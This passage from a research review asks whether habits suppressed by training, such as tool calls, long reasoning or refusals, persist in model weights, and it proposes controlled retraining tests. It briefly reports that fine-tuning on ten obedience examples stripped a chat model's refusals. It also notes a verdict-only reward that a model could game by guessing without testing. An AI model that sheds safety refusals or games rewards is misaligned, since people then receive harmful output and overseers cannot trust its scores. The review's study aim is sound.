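Research on forgetting gives a more general reason to expect that trained behaviour remains in a network after it stops appearing. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

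To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the second half returned to 96%, even after the training on new people. An invented person's birthday can't be worked out from anyone else's, so retraining couldn't have taught the model those answers. The model must have kept the facts and lost only the way of using them to answer questions. They call this spurious forgetting.

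The test works because facts are arbitrary, so learning some of them doesn't teach a model the others. But teaching a model to search on half of a set of questions will very likely make it search on the other half, even if it never had the habit. A test of a retained habit therefore needs a separate control.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how facts can disappear and come back. In their toy model, every fact has a key (roughly, its subject) and an answer. All the keys share a common part of strength α, because questions of the same type resemble each other. Learning new facts moves the representation of every old fact at a rate of approximately

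rate of movement = −α × average error on the new facts

The old facts all shift together, so the differences between them survive. But the shift favours the answers to the new facts over the old ones. Smaller changes specific to each fact mostly cancel at first, then slowly build up and do lasting damage.

Continued training can also reverse the shift. The network rescales its activations to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the part of the activations that encodes the details of each fact, including the new ones. Once the model has learned those details, the shift interferes with them and training removes it. In a transformer trained on invented biographies, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered without any further training on them, and then slowly declined. Subtracting the common shift removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

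Palit and colleagues also tried this on OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained language model. They trained it on facts about invented people in one run and on the manufacturers of real products in another. Recall of old facts dropped in both runs but recovered during training only in the run on invented people. They suggest that a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training never undoes it.

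They then removed the single strongest direction from the change that training had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both runs but somewhat reduced recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

A penalty on tool calls might work like the product facts. It pushes the model towards fewer calls on many different questions, and making fewer calls keeps increasing the reward as long as the penalty applies. If most of the resulting change lies along one direction in the weights, the old habit may still be intact. This is a conjecture, because the experiments concern facts and only one pretrained model. Anyone with a model's weights from before and after the penalty could easily test it by removing the strongest direction of the change and counting the tool calls, with a random direction as the control.

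The slow damage to individual facts suggests the opposite. A short correction may mostly hide a habit while a much longer one gradually weakens it, so a retraining test at a single checkpoint could give the wrong impression of the method.

### A theorem prover that stopped calling tools

*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of lost and restored tool use. It examines Goedel-Prover-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The model's developers started from Qwen3-32B, a general model with good tool use. They fine-tuned it on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, then used reinforcement learning on Lean problems.

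The specialised model almost completely lost the ability to call tools. On the main single-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which covers tools such as weather services and databases, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.6% after fine-tuning. The checkpoint after reinforcement learning scored 18.1%.

Chung and colleagues first tried to restore tool use by merging models. They interpolated between the weights of the specialised model and those of Qwen3-32B in steps of 10%, and told each mixture to use a search tool while proving theorems. As the share of Qwen3-32B rose, the mixtures made at least one working tool call on more problems, but their proofs got worse. No mixture combined strong proving with reliable tool use. Merging also can't show that the ability survived specialisation, because it adds weights from a model that never lost it.

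The other approach was a small amount of further training. No available model could produce good examples alone, because Qwen3-32B could search but wrote poor Lean, and Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote good Lean but couldn't search. So Qwen3-32B searched a library of theorems, and Goedel-Prover-V2 used the results to write the proof. The researchers kept only proofs that passed the computer check and used a retrieved theorem. From the remaining 18,000 examples, they chose 100 with varied searches and good use of the results.

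| Model | Single-turn tool calls | Correctly making no call when no tool is relevant | Basic multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.4% | 80.0% | 63.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 after fine-tuning | 4.6% | 95.8% | 0% |
| With 100 examples | 83.8% | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| With 1,000 examples | 83.5% | 36.3% | 27.5% |
| With 18,000 examples | 80.2% | 49.2% | 9.5% |
| With 120,000 examples | 77.2% | 67.1% | 2.0% |

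The 100 examples restored accuracy to 83.8% on tools unrelated to Lean, and larger sets did no better. The checkpoint after reinforcement learning recovered to 85.8% with the same 100 examples. The restored ability also helped with proofs. With 32 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 48 of 186 problems on a university-level test, up from 40.

Training used only 100 examples, but it went through them 128 times, for 12,800 passes in total. Chung and colleagues describe the training data as free of calls in the style of JSON, the common data format that the leaderboard uses. The change of format was smaller than this description suggests, because the example they print contains a JSON object, with the tool's name and inputs, inside a pair of XML tags. Recovery on multi-turn tasks was also poor at every size.

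They argue that specialisation suppressed tool use without destroying it. If the ability had been erased, they would expect recovery to need much more data and to be limited to Lean. They also note that during merging, models began mentioning tools well before they could call them properly.

It is plausible that the penalty only suppressed the habit, but the experiment doesn't establish this. A strong language model that had never learned to call tools might also learn the skill from 100 good examples and apply it to other tools. In that case, rapid recovery would show only that tool calling is easy to learn. To tell the two explanations apart, the experiment would need to give the same 100 examples to a similar model with no history of tool use. Such a model is hard to find now that examples of tool calls are so common in training data.

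### Does a lost ability tell us about a lost habit?

Goedel-Prover-V2 lost its tool use because it trained on an enormous amount of material without tools, not because its calls were penalised. A penalty usually leaves a model in a very different state. The 7B model trained with AdaTIR made almost no Python calls on grade-school problems but still made about 1.5 per problem on the AIME, so it kept the ability to call Python. It may have lost the tendency to do so when it doesn't need to.

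The restored prover doesn't show a tendency of that kind returning either. More than 99% of its proof attempts included a search, but the prompts told it to use the search tool, so the figure mostly reflects instruction-following rather than habit.

The questions with no relevant tool are better evidence about habits. The restored model wrongly called a tool on about 78% of them, compared with 20% for Qwen3-32B. An old habit should return to roughly its old level, but this rate is almost four times as high, so the 100 examples seem to have taught a new habit of overuse. The specialised model's 95.8% score on these questions doesn't show good judgement, because a model that can hardly write a valid call will make few unneeded ones.

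Chung and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every example contained a call. That is probably part of the cause, but the larger sets had the same bias and led to fewer wrong calls. Repeating 100 examples 128 times may have made the overuse worse, since training went through the set of 18,000 only once. If a little training can create this much overuse, a habit's fast return in a penalised model doesn't prove that it had remained in the network.

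The closest parallel among penalised models is the 27B model whose tool calls fell to 0.01 per rollout under OTC-PO. A small set of good examples might well restore its searches. The set should also include examples in which the model correctly answers without a tool, because otherwise the model could end up searching more than it did before the penalty.

Zheng and colleagues also describe the return of a tendency rather than a skill. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused every harmful request in a standard test. After ten passes through ten examples that taught it to be absolutely obedient, it refused none. Ten passes through ten refusals then raised its score to about 99%. Refusing is much more like a habit than knowing a birthday is, and it returned with almost no training. But the retraining examples were themselves refusals, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly a model without safety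 training would have learned to refuse from the same ten.

### Retraining without the penalty

None of the tool-call studies described so far trained a corrected model again on an outcome-only reward and checked whether its calls increased faster than those of a model that never had the habit. A search found no such test for reasoning length either.

The study closest to this question is *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which had a practical aim. It trained a 35B model to judge whether a program is correct and, if it isn't, to find an input that breaks it. Without a length penalty, the model's median response grew from 22,600 tokens to 29,500 in 50 steps, and more attempts ran out of time. With a penalty on long successful responses at every step, the median fell from 25,900 to 17,200 and then to 12,900. During the last part of that fall, the model's success rate at breaking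 faulty programs dropped from 62.3% to 59.1%.

Deng and colleagues therefore alternated between phases with the penalty and phases with the original reward. Each phase without the penalty is a small retraining test that could show whether reasoning length returned faster than it had first grown. But they were studying efficient training and don't report how fast it returned. They also had no comparison model, and in their setting reasoning was getting longer even in a model that had never been penalised.

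Such drift is common, which is the main reason to use a comparison model. *Anti-Length Shift* tracked questions that a model answered correctly in every rollout at the start of training. GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every rollout is correct, yet answers to these questions still got longer as the model trained on others. Fine-tuning on examples had the same effect. If a penalised model's answers lengthen under an outcome-only reward, it may be doing what any model would do in that training.

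*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and attributes the growth to the way training minimises its loss, not to an inherent tendency of the model to write more. The evidence is a PPO run on only four olympiad problems, in which loss fell as response length rose. PPO averages the loss over the length of the response, so this correlation doesn't show whether the loss affected the length or the length affected the loss. But if the loss causes some of the growth, a regrowth test has to use the same loss for both models.

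Response length and the number of tool calls can also drift downward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank a model's responses to almost nothing. With the paper's own reward but no length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only the verdict on each program, tool calls fell from 4.9 per rollout to below one, although they were not penalised. About 85% of the training programs were faulty, so the model could do well by guessing "faulty" without testing anything. A penalised model retrained on that reward would keep making few calls, and someone might wrongly conclude that its habit was gone.

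Length can grow back even while the penalty is still in force. In *DLER*, Liu and colleagues found that under a token limit, responses first shrank rapidly and then slowly grew to fill the limit. The reward doesn't penalize tokens below the limit, so it allows some regrowth. In a poorly configured run, responses stayed at about 2,000 tokens despite a limit of 4,000. Liu and colleagues explain that the model had overfitted to easy questions, because around half of the questions produced no reward early in training. Whether length grows back therefore depends on the training set-up as well as on what the model retains.

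If a model makes very few tool calls, retraining it with GRPO would also yield almost no rollouts with a call to learn from, as with the collapsed 27B model. The habit could therefore take a long time to return even if it were fully intact. Retraining on a few worked examples with calls would avoid this, provided the comparison model gets the same examples.

Researchers could run the test cleanly with the misleading tags that Yang and colleagues used. The model had not learned to treat a web-index tag as a cue to search before their training, so a model without the habit is easy to make. Researchers could train one copy on factual questions with the tag, until the tag triggers searches on maths problems, and another on the same questions without it, so that both get the same practice at searching. They would then apply the judge's penalty to both copies until neither searched on tagged maths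 problems.

In the last stage, both copies would train on tagged factual questions with no penalty. Searching helps on those questions, so both would sample many searches. If the tag again triggered searches on maths after 5 steps in the first copy but only after 25 in the second, the penalty would have left much of the association in place. If both took 25 steps, the penalty would have passed the retraining half of the test for removal. The original runs took only 30 steps each, so the whole experiment could be repeated with several random seeds.
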